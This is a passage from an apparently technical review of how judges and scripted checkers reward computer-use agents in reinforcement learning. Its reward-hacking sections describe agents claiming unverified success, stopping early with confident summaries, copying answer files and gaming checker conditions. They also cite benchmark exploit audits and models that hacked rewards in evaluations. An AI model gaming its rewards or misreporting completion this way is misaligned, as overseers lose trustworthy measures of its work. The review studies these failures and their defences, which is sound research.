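| OS-Themis | 17.56% | 22.53% | 42.76% | 25.63% |
| SeekJudge | 38.86% | 27.99% | 48.91% | 31.63% |

Agents trained with SeekJudge scored an average of 3.3 points higher on the test tasks than those trained with the checkers (standard error 1.15). On the training tasks, the checker-trained agents scored seven to eight points higher, which Wan and colleagues attribute to their having learned to maximize the checkers' verdict on those tasks. The checkers also scored the test tasks, so SeekJudge's lead there doesn't come from a more lenient measure of success.

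### Why the judge might train a better agent

One possible reason is that SeekJudge gives a more detailed reward than pass or fail:

reward = score for the whole attempt + 2 × average step score

A step scores +0.15 if it completes part of the task, −0.05 if it is a detour, and −0.15 if it is a harmful mistake or a false claim of completion. In the March task, a good attempt might have ten actions, three of which each complete part of the task while the rest score 0. The step scores would add 2 × 0.45 ÷ 10 = 0.09 to the reward. They would add only 0.03 for an attempt of the same length that skipped the save and falsely claimed success.

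This could help most when all eight attempts in a group fail, because SeekJudge can still rank them by how much each one accomplished.

Wan and colleagues tested the effect of this detail by training UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the Impress tasks with simpler versions of the reward.

| Reward | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Checker, pass or fail | 43.00% | 30.43% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 21.08% | 35.94% |
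| SeekJudge, continuous score | 24.25% | 33.62% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score and step scores | 30.06% | 38.84% |

Training on SeekJudge beat training on the checker by 5.5 points even when SeekJudge gave only a pass-or-fail verdict, so more detailed scoring can't be the whole explanation. The continuous score alone didn't help, and adding step scores gave the best result. These differences are uncertain because repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, which means a difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points.

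The ablation also used the setting that favored judges most. In that setting, agents trained with CUAJudge and OS-Themis, which return only pass or fail, also beat the agent trained with the checker, scoring 33.5% and 32.5% on the test tasks. But when Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on the same Impress tasks, both judges produced agents that scored more than eight points below the checker's.

Overfitting may be a better explanation. Each run included 4,800 attempts at 12 to 24 tasks, or 200 to 400 per task, so an agent could learn those particular tasks without becoming much better at using the application. In the ablation, the agent trained on SeekJudge's pass-or-fail verdicts succeeded half as often as the checker-trained agent on the training tasks but more often on the test tasks. We would expect this result if the checker-trained agent had overfitted, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.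 If it is right, the judge-trained agent's lead should shrink with a larger training set, such as the 10,858 checker-scored tasks used to train CUA-Gym's agents.

SeekJudge may also have rewarded correct work that the checkers rejected. An agent can't learn a valid method that its reward always rejects, but Wan and colleagues don't report how often the checkers rejected correct work in their training runs.

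### How certain the lead is

The standard error of 1.15 reflects only the variation between repeated runs, which Wan and colleagues estimated from three pairs of runs. SeekJudge's lead over the checker also varied between models and groups of tasks:

| Base model | Chrome | Impress | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | +3.5 points | +8.4 points | +3.3 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +6.1 points | +0.9 points | −2.5 points |

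These six differences give a standard error of about 1.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to +7.3. The results are therefore stronger evidence that SeekJudge matched the checker than that it surpassed it.

The test sets are also very small. One Ubuntu task is worth 8.3 points, so UI-TARS's lead of 3.3 points in that group is less than half a task. A variant of SeekJudge gave each step its own reward in addition to the shared one. This lowered UI-TARS's test success on the Ubuntu tasks by 10.0 points and raised Qwen's by 10.3, which suggests that single results in this group are unstable. All the tasks come from one benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show whether the result holds for other software.

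Averaging over checkpoints reduces noise but favors rewards that agents learn from quickly. The SeekJudge agents led at all five checkpoints, but the checker-trained agents improved steadily throughout the run, so with more training they might have caught up.

SeekJudge wasn't fully independent of the checkers either, because it was calibrated on the untrained agents' attempts at tasks in the same three groups, with labels from the checkers. CUAJudge and OS-Themis had no such calibration. To test its effect, Wan and colleagues trained UI-TARS on Impress again, using a version of SeekJudge calibrated without any of UI-TARS's own attempts. Test success was 36.5%, compared with 38.8% with the original calibration and 30.4% with the checker as the reward.

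Most of SeekJudge's lead therefore remained, but the control is only partial. It covers one model and one group of tasks, the combination where SeekJudge had its largest lead. The replacement calibration also used labels from three benchmarks, and the labels in one of them, OmniGUIRewardBench, come from checkers.

### How much the choice of judge matters

Replacing a checker with one of the other two judges, CUAJudge or OS-Themis, can also make an agent worse. With Qwen3-VL-8B, agents trained on either judge scored 4.5 to 5 points lower on the test tasks than agents trained on the checker. With UI-TARS, agents trained on CUAJudge scored 1.6 points higher than those trained on the checker, and agents trained on OS-Themis scored 0.4 points lower, but both differences are small enough to be chance. Averaged over all six settings, agents trained on either judge did worse on the test tasks at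 the end of training than at step 15. CUAJudge's verdicts also agreed less and less with the checkers' during the Qwen runs.

The most similar experiment, from October 2026, compares judges only with one another. Wang and colleagues, who developed VeriCUA, trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking on 206 single-application OSWorld tasks. The rewards came from ZeroGUI's judge, which reads only the recording, or from VeriCUA, which can inspect the live machine, before or after VeriCUA's own training.

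The test counted a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. On 74 new tasks that combine several applications, the agent solved 13 before training, 15 after training with either ZeroGUI's judge or the untrained VeriCUA, and 17 after training with the trained VeriCUA. This order is plausible, but the best judge's lead is only two tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that, during the agent's training, the trained VeriCUA agreed with the checkers on 81.4% of attempts and the untrained version on 77.8%. But no agent in the experiment learned from the checkers' scores, so the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the SeekJudge result.

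Judges can also provide rewards for training agents on live websites, where reliable checkers are often unavailable. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 2,200 web tasks. After a short imitation phase, the model averaged 52.0% on three benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 as the judge raised the average to 68.4%.

They then replaced GPT-4.1 with an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on 12,500 of GPT-4.1's verdicts. The resulting agent averaged 68.3%. It did 5.2 points worse on WebVoyager's tasks but 4.7 points better on DeepShop, a set of shopping tasks. A typical training run needs 43,200 verdicts, which cost about \$545 with GPT-4.1. At the same price per verdict, labeling the small judge's training data would cost about \$158.

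The small judge needed that training. When Yang and colleagues used an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the agent earned higher rewards during training but did clearly worse on test tasks.

OpenWebRL's training set was about a hundred times larger than SeekJudge's, so large gains from training on a judge are not limited to sets of a few dozen tasks. But two of the three benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, also use judges to score agents. If those judges make some of the same errors as the training judge, the test results may be too high.

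### Training data that only a judge can score

A judge can also help by scoring attempts for which no rule is available. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained web agents with rewards for single actions. Its judge sees the current screenshot and a proposed action and decides whether the action would advance the task. The paper compares this judge with a rule that gives credit only if the action matches the one the agent took at the same point in a successful attempt.

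The first comparison of the two rewards used only situations from successful attempts. On WebVoyager's tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 27.5% to 34.7% with the rule, 36.6% with Qwen3-VL-4B as the judge and 36.8% with GPT-5-mini. The two judges were almost equally useful, although Qwen was much more lenient: its average reward was above 0.7, and GPT-5-mini's was about 0.5. Because GRPO compares actions within a group, a judge that scores all of them too high by the same amount does little harm.

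The full system also learned from situations in failed attempts, where the rule had no correct action to compare against. Its success rate was 42.4%, so most of its lead over the rule probably came from the additional training data. The experiment provides weaker evidence about checkers that inspect the final state, because the rule only compared actions and another judge, GPT-5, scored the test.

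*MobileRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of reward to train phone agents. The researchers had checkers for 2,000 AndroidWorld training tasks but none for 1,103 new tasks in AndroidLab's apps, so for those they trained a 9-billion-parameter judge on several thousand labeled attempts. Most labels for the new tasks came from majority votes among strong commercial models, while labels for attempts at AndroidLab's test tasks came from checkers. The best version of the judge was correct on 86% of 1,000 attempts with verified labels. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same attempts to choose the best version.

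When an agent trained on both sets of tasks at once, its success rate rose more smoothly on the AndroidWorld tasks than on the others. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the checkers' greater accuracy. But the sets also differ in their apps, number of tasks and probably difficulty, any of which could affect how smoothly the success rate rose.

An agent based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better after training on both the judge-scored tasks and AndroidWorld, but one based on GLM-4.1V-9B did better after training on AndroidWorld alone, where checkers scored every task. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen agent's success rate on AndroidLab's test tasks rose from 38.7% to 42.5%. The GLM agent's rose from 45.0% to 53.6%, even though it had trained only on AndroidWorld tasks. The different base models may explain some of that gap.

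## Reward hacking of judges and of checkers

A judge can accept a failed attempt because it misreads a screenshot or overlooks part of the instruction. This ordinary mistake becomes reward hacking when training teaches the agent behavior that triggers it more often. This can happen without the agent intending it or having any information about the judge. If attempts that end with a confident summary receive higher rewards than those that don't, GRPO makes such summaries more frequent, whether or not the work is complete.

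An error rate measured before training therefore can't reveal hacking. Detecting it requires comparing the reward during the training run with a second measure that doesn't influence the agent.

### Two verdicts on every attempt

The SeekJudge experiment provides the clearest measurement. In the Qwen3-VL-8B runs, Wan and colleagues recorded verdicts from both the reward in use and OSWorld's checker on every training attempt. The table shows how the two pass rates changed over 75 steps, in percentage points averaged over the three groups of tasks. The last two columns give the reward's pass rate minus the checker's.

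| Reward | Rise under the reward | Rise under the checker | Difference | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

The agent trained with CUAJudge improved by 30.1 points according to CUAJudge's verdicts, more than any other agent in the table, but by only 5.1 points according to the checker. CUAJudge accepted fewer attempts than the checker at the start of training and far more at the end.

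CUAJudge's error rates must have changed as the agent changed. If they had stayed fixed, the judge's pass rate could have risen by no more than the checker's, which rose by 5.1 points, but the judge's rose by more.

OS-Themis has the smallest difference between the two verdicts, partly because its agent improved so little. The checker confirmed 63% of the rise under OS-Themis, less than the 69% under SeekJudge. Resistance to hacking also doesn't by itself make a reward useful. The agents trained with OS-Themis and CUAJudge did about equally well on the test tasks, although the difference between the verdicts was almost nine times larger for CUAJudge.

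### What the two verdicts can miss

The difference includes both hacking and valid work that the checker rejects. An agent might learn a correct method that the judge accepts but the checker rejects, which would widen the difference just as exploiting the judge's errors would.

Earlier reviews of OSWorld-Verified found that 14% to 21% of the checkers' rejections were wrong. The checker rejected about 55% of the CUAJudge agent's training attempts, so wrong rejections at those rates would account for 8 to 11 points. That is less than half of the 25-point difference, even if the checker rejected no valid attempts at the start of training. But the reviews covered other agents, and training could have made valid but rejected methods more common. Someone would have to read the attempts to determine how much of the difference was hacking.

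The log can also miss hacking. If the judge and the checker both accept a blank PDF, the gap doesn't change when the agent learns to export one. New false positives can also cancel out new false negatives, because the gap is a net difference.

The value in the checker's row is zero by definition, because the reward and the second verdict were the same. It doesn't show that the agent avoided exploiting the checker's weaknesses. Testing that would require a person or a strong judge to review the attempts the checker accepted.

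### Training curves from other experiments

Yang and colleagues report another case from GUI training in OpenWebRL, where training with an untrained judge produced high rewards but poor test results. They call this clear reward hacking. The high rewards alone are weak evidence, because a lenient judge gives high scores from the first step. The poor test results are stronger evidence, although they could also come from a judge whose errors were frequent but didn't increase during training. A second verdict on the training attempts would distinguish the two explanations.

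The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* gives a counterexample. ByteDance's reward model had an F1 of 83.8 on 300 human-labeled attempts, with a relatively high false positive rate. The training reward rose steadily, but researchers who inspected the rewards by hand found no substantial signs of hacking. Success also rose on benchmarks scored by checkers, from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld, which would not have happened if the agent had learned only to get high scores from the reward model.

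The researchers suggest that the false positives did little harm because a failed attempt still contains many correct steps worth reinforcing. This is plausible when an attempt goes wrong in one place, but less reassuring if the same necessary step is always missing, since the reward then also reinforces leaving it out. Manual inspection could miss such a gradual change, and a log of two verdicts would be more likely to catch it.

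Few GUI cases have published curves, so a robotics experiment is a useful parallel. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on an assembly task, using a vision-language model to detect success. Over five runs, the model's reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. Such models often signaled success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the object.

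### How an agent can exploit a judge

Pass rates don't reveal what an agent did to earn undeserved rewards, but judges' known errors suggest what it could learn.

The simplest way an agent might hack a judge is to make an unsupported claim, like the one about the "git status" command that several judges in OSReward accepted. If a judge accepts such a claim, an incomplete attempt earns the same reward as a complete one.

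Stopping early with a confident summary also helps the agent because a shorter attempt has fewer chances to go wrong. But shorter attempts alone are not evidence of hacking. In OpenWebRL, the average length of attempts on test tasks fell from 14.0 to 8.9 steps during training while the success rate rose. UI-TARS-2 also needed fewer steps on general web tasks as its reward increased. A fall in length is more worrying if success on held-out tasks doesn't improve.

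An agent can also learn to produce a plausible screen. DigiRL's judge, which checks for a single satisfactory state, could reward an agent that reaches the right screen and then undoes the work. In the padding experiment by Wan and colleagues, extra screenshots made CUAJudge more lenient. An agent trained on such a judge might therefore gain from visiting unnecessary pages, though the experiment didn't test this.

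Some judges give credit for content they can't read. Shi and colleagues at Scale AI describe a judge that assessed a financial memo from extracted text, without its charts. It marked the chart requirements as met even though it stated that it couldn't verify them. After the researchers added a model that could read the charts, the judge found a bar with the wrong sign, and the memo's score fell to 0.35. The original judge's reward would have given an agent no incentive to draw charts correctly.

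### How an agent can exploit a checker

A confident summary can't change a checker's result, but an agent can satisfy the checker's conditions without doing the work. In one of Scale's tasks, an agent had to write two financial risk reports. It opened the file with the expected answers, copied the text word for word, and passed. The checker compared the reports correctly, but the agent should never have had access to the file.

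Other weaknesses come from the conditions a checker tests. Shi and colleagues found that blank templates and unedited original files could score over 80%. This can happen when many of the conditions, such as the file being valid or existing figures being unchanged, are already true before the agent starts.

Suppose four of eight attempts do nothing and score 0.8, while the other four try the task, damage something and score 0.6. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so in training, doing nothing gets an advantage of +1 and trying gets −1. CUA-Gym prevents this by requiring the starting state to score exactly 0.

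A checker that searches for keywords or numbers anywhere in a document can give full marks to a block of text with no table and no labels. One that measures overlap with expected wording can reward an agent for copying the instruction into its document. Scale also had a task that gave credit for the same figures in a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck, so an agent that copied the reference values was rewarded three times for one answer.

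Scale reports observing agents reading answer files and hardcoding results. It presents most of the other examples as weaknesses agents could exploit, and it doesn't report how often they occur or whether training made them more common.

Audits show that such weaknesses are widespread. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, introduced BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to find ways of scoring on a benchmark without doing its tasks. Each exploit had to go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during the evaluation. BenchJack found working exploits for all ten benchmarks it audited, including OSWorld and WebArena, and achieved near-perfect scores on nine. The WebArena exploit used leaked reference answers.

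*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier audit in which a Berkeley team's exploit agent scored 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks. The larger CUA-Gym agent scored about the same on OSWorld-Verified.

Many of the 219 flaws that BenchJack found come from a lack of separation between the agent and the scorer. A desktop checker has to read evidence from a machine that the agent has controlled. If that machine also holds the answers, or if the checker relies on a record that the agent can change, the score may no longer depend on whether the agent completed the task.

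These audits show which exploits are possible, but an agent trained with reinforcement learning may not learn them. BenchJack's coding agent studied the benchmark's code to look for exploits, whereas GRPO can only reinforce behavior that occurs in some attempt. A small GUI agent may never open the file that an exploit depends on. More capable models are more likely to find exploits without being trained to. Wang and colleagues, who built BenchJack, cite the evaluation organization METR's finding that two models from 2025, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hacked the reward in over 30% of evaluation runs.

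The software around a scorer can also create undeserved rewards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote a judge's prompt to bring its ratings of code closer to reference scores. One revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned no ratings, so the software gave everything a default rating of 3. Because 3 was near the average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the broken prompt. A GUI training run would have a similar problem if its software counted a judge's timeout as a success.

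### Which defenses work

The most direct evidence is for removing access to the answers. Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to search for exploits and repair the benchmark in repeated rounds. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the share of tasks it could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. On WebArena and OSWorld, the share fell to zero within three rounds, though exploits that BenchJack did not find may remain. The repaired checkers must also still accept correct work, or the agent will lose rewards it has earned.

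In the systems Wahi operated, agents that could read stored answers passed 100% of the tests, although their true capability was 68%. Wahi now isolates the agents from the answers and plants test cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. In a GUI benchmark, such a case could be a task with a deliberately wrong stored answer. An agent that returns that answer has probably read the stored copy.

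A second verdict that is kept out of the reward doesn't prevent hacking, but it can show when to stop a run. Wahi issues a warning if the pass rate rises on training cases but not on held-out ones. If a task has no checker, people can label a sample of attempts. Suppose they review 100 attempts from the start of training and 100 from the end, and disagree with the judge on a quarter of them. The change in the gap between the judge's pass rate and theirs would then have a standard error of about 7 points. That is precise enough to detect CUAJudge's 25-point change but not SeekJudge's 4.2-point change.

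Training the judge on the agent's current behavior may also help. Yang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter judge on attempts collected during reinforcement learning. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 other attempts from different stages of training, and the agent trained with it improved about as steadily as the one trained with GPT-4.1. But the judge had also learned from GPT-4.1's verdicts, so comparing it with an untrained judge doesn't show how much the recent attempts mattered. SeekJudge's calibration used only attempts made before training, and its gap still grew by just 4.2 points, so constant updating isn't always necessary in a short training run.

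Researchers can also tune a judge against false positives before training begins. Gumbsch and colleagues used 3 to 10 demonstrations per robot task to revise the judge's instruction, giving correct rejections 100 times the weight of correct acceptances. This improved the robots' learning on a range of tasks. But this process of revision could settle on an instruction that rejected everything, so they repeated it from different starting points and kept the best result.

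There is weaker evidence that penalties for unsupported claims work. In an attempt with ten actions, SeekJudge's penalty for a false claim of completion lowers the reward by only 0.03, so the agent still benefits if the claim raises the score for the whole attempt by more than that. The penalty matters most when the attempts in a group have nearly equal scores, because GRPO then magnifies small differences. SeekJudge's instruction that an unverified claim is not evidence of success may offer more protection, since it applies to the larger part of the reward.

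*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) reports a related test with UI-TARS-1.5-7B on Chrome, Impress and Calc tasks. Adding SeekJudge's process rewards to an outcome reward raised the success rate from 30.4% to 31.4%, averaged over three runs. SeekJudge scores eight other kinds of step besides false claims, so this small gain is weak evidence of what the penalty for false claims does.

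Penalties for drifting from an earlier version of the agent usually use the KL divergence, which measures how much the two versions' action probabilities differ. According to *AutoGLM* (2024), WebRL limits this divergence because its training tasks keep changing, which can make the agent's behavior drift. A limit could also slow the spread of a reward hack that the earlier version rarely used, but it would slow useful learning too.

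Neither the SeekJudge experiment nor OpenWebRL used a KL penalty. When only the judge changed, the difference between the two verdicts ranged from 2.9 to 25.0 points, so a better judge can prevent much of the reward hacking without a penalty. These experiments don't show whether a penalty would have restrained the CUAJudge agent.

Training on the same attempts too many times can cause a similar divergence. When Yang and colleagues updated their agent three times on each batch, the training reward stayed high while test success peaked early and then fell. Two updates per batch gave the best result. A developer who measures held-out success throughout the run can at least keep a checkpoint from before the decline.

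## Combining state checks with a judge

Developers can keep a second verdict out of the reward and use it to detect hacking, or they can put both verdicts into the reward so that each corrects some of the other's mistakes. How well combining them works depends on the method. Adding a model's partial credit to the checker's final score appears to be the only kind of combination that published GUI experiments have compared with the checker alone. Developers use or propose other kinds without that comparison.

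### Requiring both verdicts or accepting either

Suppose a checker has a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a judge has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2, and their errors are independent. If both must accept an attempt for it to earn the reward, the combined recall is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. If acceptance by either is enough, an attempt goes unrewarded only when both reject it, so recall is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96 and the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24.

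The table adds the share of the useful training signal that survives these errors, using the earlier formula.

| Reward | Recall | False positive rate | Signal at 10% true success | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Judge alone | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Both must accept | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Either may accept | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

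Requiring both the state check and the judge to accept an attempt is best while the agent rarely succeeds, because it removes nearly all false positives. Once the agent succeeds half the time, accepting an attempt that passes either one is better, because requiring both rejects 46% of successful attempts. A training run could start by requiring both and later switch to accepting either, though this is inferred from the formula rather than shown in training.

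These products are correct only if the scorers' errors are independent. Among failed attempts, for example, the judge must be equally likely to accept an attempt whether or not the checker accepts it. This doesn't hold if both scorers tend to miss the same failures. In the March task, both might accept an attempt in which the agent forgot to press Ctrl+S, if the checker's software saves open files and the screenshots are unclear. If the judge accepts every failure that the checker accepts, requiring both to accept leaves the false positive rate at 0.05, the checker's own rate. Depending on the overlap, requiring both can give a recall from 0.50 to 0.60 and a false positive rate from 0 to 0.05. Requiring only one can give a recall from 0.90 to 1.00 and a false positive rate from 0.20 to 0.25.

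Training may also increase the overlap between the two scorers' errors. When both must accept an attempt, the only failures rewarded are those that both wrongly accept, so GRPO reinforces them. Measuring the overlap requires human labels for attempts that both have scored.

*ClawGUI* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses both a script and a judge to train phone agents on emulators. The script inspects the app's state and database, and the judge assesses the final screen. The paper doesn't specify which verdict prevails when the two disagree, and it doesn't compare the combination with the script alone.

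Requiring attempts to pass several tests is less risky when the scores only select demonstrations for imitation, because rejecting a good attempt mostly wastes the effort of producing it. In *OS-Helix*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a desktop agent that can also run code. They discarded demonstrations that failed either the task's evaluator or separate quality checks. After these and other filters, about 31,000 of 83,000 training samples remained.

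### Scale AI's rubrics, scripts and gates

Shi and colleagues at Scale AI combine the two scorers within a single task, so that scripts decide the essential facts and a judge grades what scripts can't measure. Their procedure has five parts:

1. People write a rubric that captures what professionals in the field consider correct.
2. Developers convert every item that a script can assess accurately into a scripted check.
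3. A judge grades the remaining items, after a human expert has verified the judge's inputs.
4. Each new script must lower the score of deliberately damaged work before it goes into use, which is a form of mutation testing.
5. Essential facts become hard gates that can fail the whole piece of work, and the other items earn partial credit.

For a financial memo, scripts could check the totals and a judge could assess whether the explanation fits them.

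One reason to move items from the judge to scripted checks is that scripts score more consistently. Scale gave its production judge three identical copies of the same output, and the judge scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. The scripted checker gave all three the same score. If those copies formed a GRPO group, the judge's scores would give them advantages of −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02, so training would discourage one copy and reinforce the other two. This single example doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but it supports using scripts for counts and format checks.

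Scale also reports that its scripts and its judge agreed on 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed, and that people settled the disagreements by hand. The scripts therefore rarely rejected what the judge accepted, but this figure doesn't show whether they caught what the judge rejected. A script that passed everything would have scored 100%. Passing an item that should be rejected is the more worrying error, as Scale's own test with altered figures showed.

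The judge's inputs matter as much as the division of work. The judge that credited charts it couldn't see also gave a known-perfect reference memo a score of 0.5. With a vision model to read the charts, the same memo scored 0.98. The article doesn't explain why the memo lost half its score if the first judge was passing the chart items, so that judge may have had more than one fault. Running a judge on a reference answer is a simple way to find such problems, although a high score wouldn't show whether the judge credits content it can't see.

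Gates also have drawbacks. Five gates that each wrongly fail 2% of correct work, independently of one another, would together zero out about 10% of correct attempts. On a hard task, all eight attempts in a group may fail the same gate, and if that sets their rewards to zero, the agent loses the partial credit that was meant to help it learn. A gate could instead cap the score at a low value, which would still let training rank the failed attempts. Scale doesn't report training an agent with its method, so the effect of either kind of gate on learning is unknown.

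### Dividing criteria and tasks between scripts and judges

Some systems divide the criteria between the two scorers and give neither a veto. *C-World* (2026), which creates environments for computer-use agents, uses execution logs to check whether tool calls had the right format, whether steps occurred in the required order, and how many different sources the agent consulted. Three language models vote on criteria that need interpretation, such as whether the agent completed the task and how well it handled trade-offs.

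*RECREATIONWORLD* tests rebuilt applications with scripts and with a judge that compares screenshots with written statements about the original. It reports the two scores separately and averages them when it needs a single number. Reporting both is useful because an application that scores 1.0 and 0.5 has the same average as one that scores 0.75 on both. If the judge's software fails, the test has to run again, so a technical fault doesn't count against the agent.

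Other developers score each task with either a script or a judge. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes phone agents trained with scripts on tasks that have clear success criteria, and with a judge on complex tasks whose scripts would take too much work to write. The scripts have full access to the emulated phone. The combined system agreed with human labels 83% of the time, but this figure doesn't separate the scripts' errors from the judge's.

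GRPO compares attempts only within a task, so a lenient judge on one task doesn't make attempts at another task look worse when a strict checker scores them. The agent still learns whatever the judge wrongly accepts on the judged tasks.

The choice between a script and a judge often depends on access to the device. Tang and colleagues use only a judge on physical phones because they can't get the system access a script needs. Yang and colleagues try to make more desktop tasks checkable by script by turning the result into a file, for example by exporting data held only in an application's memory. They use a judge when the result depends on visual appearance, and both a script and a judge when each supplies evidence the other lacks.

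For reinforcement learning, however, Yang and colleagues used only tasks with scripted evaluators. They say that developers typically exclude judges from the reward because judges are brittle, and that excluding them limits the variety of training tasks. OpenWebRL and MobileRL are exceptions: both trained agents on judges' verdicts when tasks lacked scripted checkers.

*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), which builds on MAI-UI, uses a judge and scripts at different training stages. The judge selects useful steps for imitation, including correct steps and recoveries from failed attempts. According to the report, this worked at least as well as imitating complete attempts chosen by scripts. Online reinforcement learning in its simulated environments uses scripts because a precise outcome matters more there.

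The judge also helps build those scripts. Several agents attempt each generated task, and the judge assesses whether the script's verdicts fit the recorded evidence. This process produced about 10,000 tasks with validated scripts. The judge therefore influences which scripts are used in training, even though its verdicts don't set the reward.

### Using checkers to measure a judge

When a task has a scripted state check, developers can score attempts with both the check and the judge, then use the check's results to estimate the judge's error rates. OmniGUIRewardBench does this with existing benchmarks.

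The checker's mistakes can distort the estimate of the judge's false positive rate. Suppose the checker and judge from the first table score 1,000 attempts, half of which succeed, and their errors are independent. The checker rejects 675 attempts, including 200 that succeeded. The judge accepts 180 of those 200 successes and 95 of the 475 real failures. If the checker's verdicts are treated as correct, the judge appears to accept 275 of 675 failures, or 41%, but its true false positive rate is 20%.

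People could correct most of this by reviewing the disagreements, as Wan and colleagues did for the 71 attempts on which Codex and the checkers differed. But in this example the judge and the checker would also share 25 errors, which this review would miss. Reviewing a random sample of the attempts on which they agree would help find those.

Developers rely on judges for tasks whose results scripts can't read, such as those involving visual layout or live services. A judge may be more or less accurate on these tasks than on the file and settings tasks used to measure it, so developers need some human labels for the unscripted tasks too.

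### Adding partial credit to a checker's verdict

Researchers have compared only one combination against a checker alone. In it, the checker decides whether an attempt succeeded and a model adds credit for useful steps, so the agent can learn even when every attempt fails.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called ADMIRE. After an agent completes a task, a language model turns the successful attempt into a list of milestones. If the agent later finds a better route, the model revises the list. A text encoder compares the description of each new action with the next milestone, which counts as reached if the two are similar enough.

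In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra credit. In a failed attempt, every step earns credit equal to the fraction of milestones reached, and the steps that reach a milestone also earn a bonus. The weight of this credit shrinks as training continues.

For the March task, the milestones might be renaming the sheet, saving the workbook and exporting the PDF. ADMIRE requires them in order, so an agent that renames the sheet and exports the PDF but never saves would get credit for only one of the three. This requirement can also penalize valid work. An agent that exports before it saves would miss the last milestone, even though the checker would count the attempt as a success. Because the comparison uses text rather than screenshots, an action with the right description but no effect could earn credit.

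Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *StainFlow*, avoid a fixed list of milestones. A vision-language model identifies things the task involves that should be visible on the screen, such as a contact's name or a phone number. Each one has a score that equals the model's confidence when it is visible and decays when it isn't, usually by half per step. When a score is high or changes, the model gathers related screenshots from the whole attempt and decides whether the step made new progress. The step's reward is:

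step reward = 0.4 × weighted average visibility score + 0.6 × (new progress)

The last term is 1 for a step that made verified progress and 0 otherwise. Visibility alone is a weak sign of progress. In a version that used only the visibility scores, steps in failed attempts averaged 0.62. The agent trained with that version succeeded on 56.0% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 60.3% for the full method.

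The next table shows success rates on AndroidWorld, whose scripts supplied the outcome reward in both experiments. Hao and colleagues also tested ADMIRE and OS-Themis as sources of partial credit. Where there are two figures, the models that assigned the partial credit had 9 and 27 billion parameters.

| Experiment and agent | Before training | Checker alone | Checker with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
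| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18.1% | 26.7% | ADMIRE: 31.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.8% | 39.7% | ADMIRE: 44.0% |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.3% | 54.3% | ADMIRE: 56.9%, 57.8% |
| | | | OS-Themis: 58.6%, 60.3% |
| | | | StainFlow: 60.3%, 62.3% |

Every version with partial credit beat the checker alone. ADMIRE gained 4.3 points in its own experiments, or five of the 116 tasks, and three or four tasks in the experiment by Hao and colleagues. StainFlow gained seven to nine tasks. The consistent improvement is more convincing than any single gain. Hao and colleagues generated their training tasks from the same templates as the test tasks, with different random details, so their results don't show whether the gains carry over to new kinds of task. There is some evidence that ADMIRE's gains do. On MobileMiniWob++, a separate set of small interface tasks,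 it scored 2.0 points higher than the checker-trained agent with the 3B model and 10.0 points higher with the 7B model.

Zheng and colleagues report that ADMIRE's 7B agent solved 19.0% of the hard AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 9.5% for an agent trained on the checker alone. Those percentages are consistent with four and two tasks out of 21. The checker-trained agent's results by difficulty also add up to 42 solved tasks, not the 46 in the main results, so the breakdown is only a rough guide. A test of ADMIRE's parts gives better evidence of where the gain comes from. Removing the k ÷ K credit from failed attempts hurt performance more than any other change.

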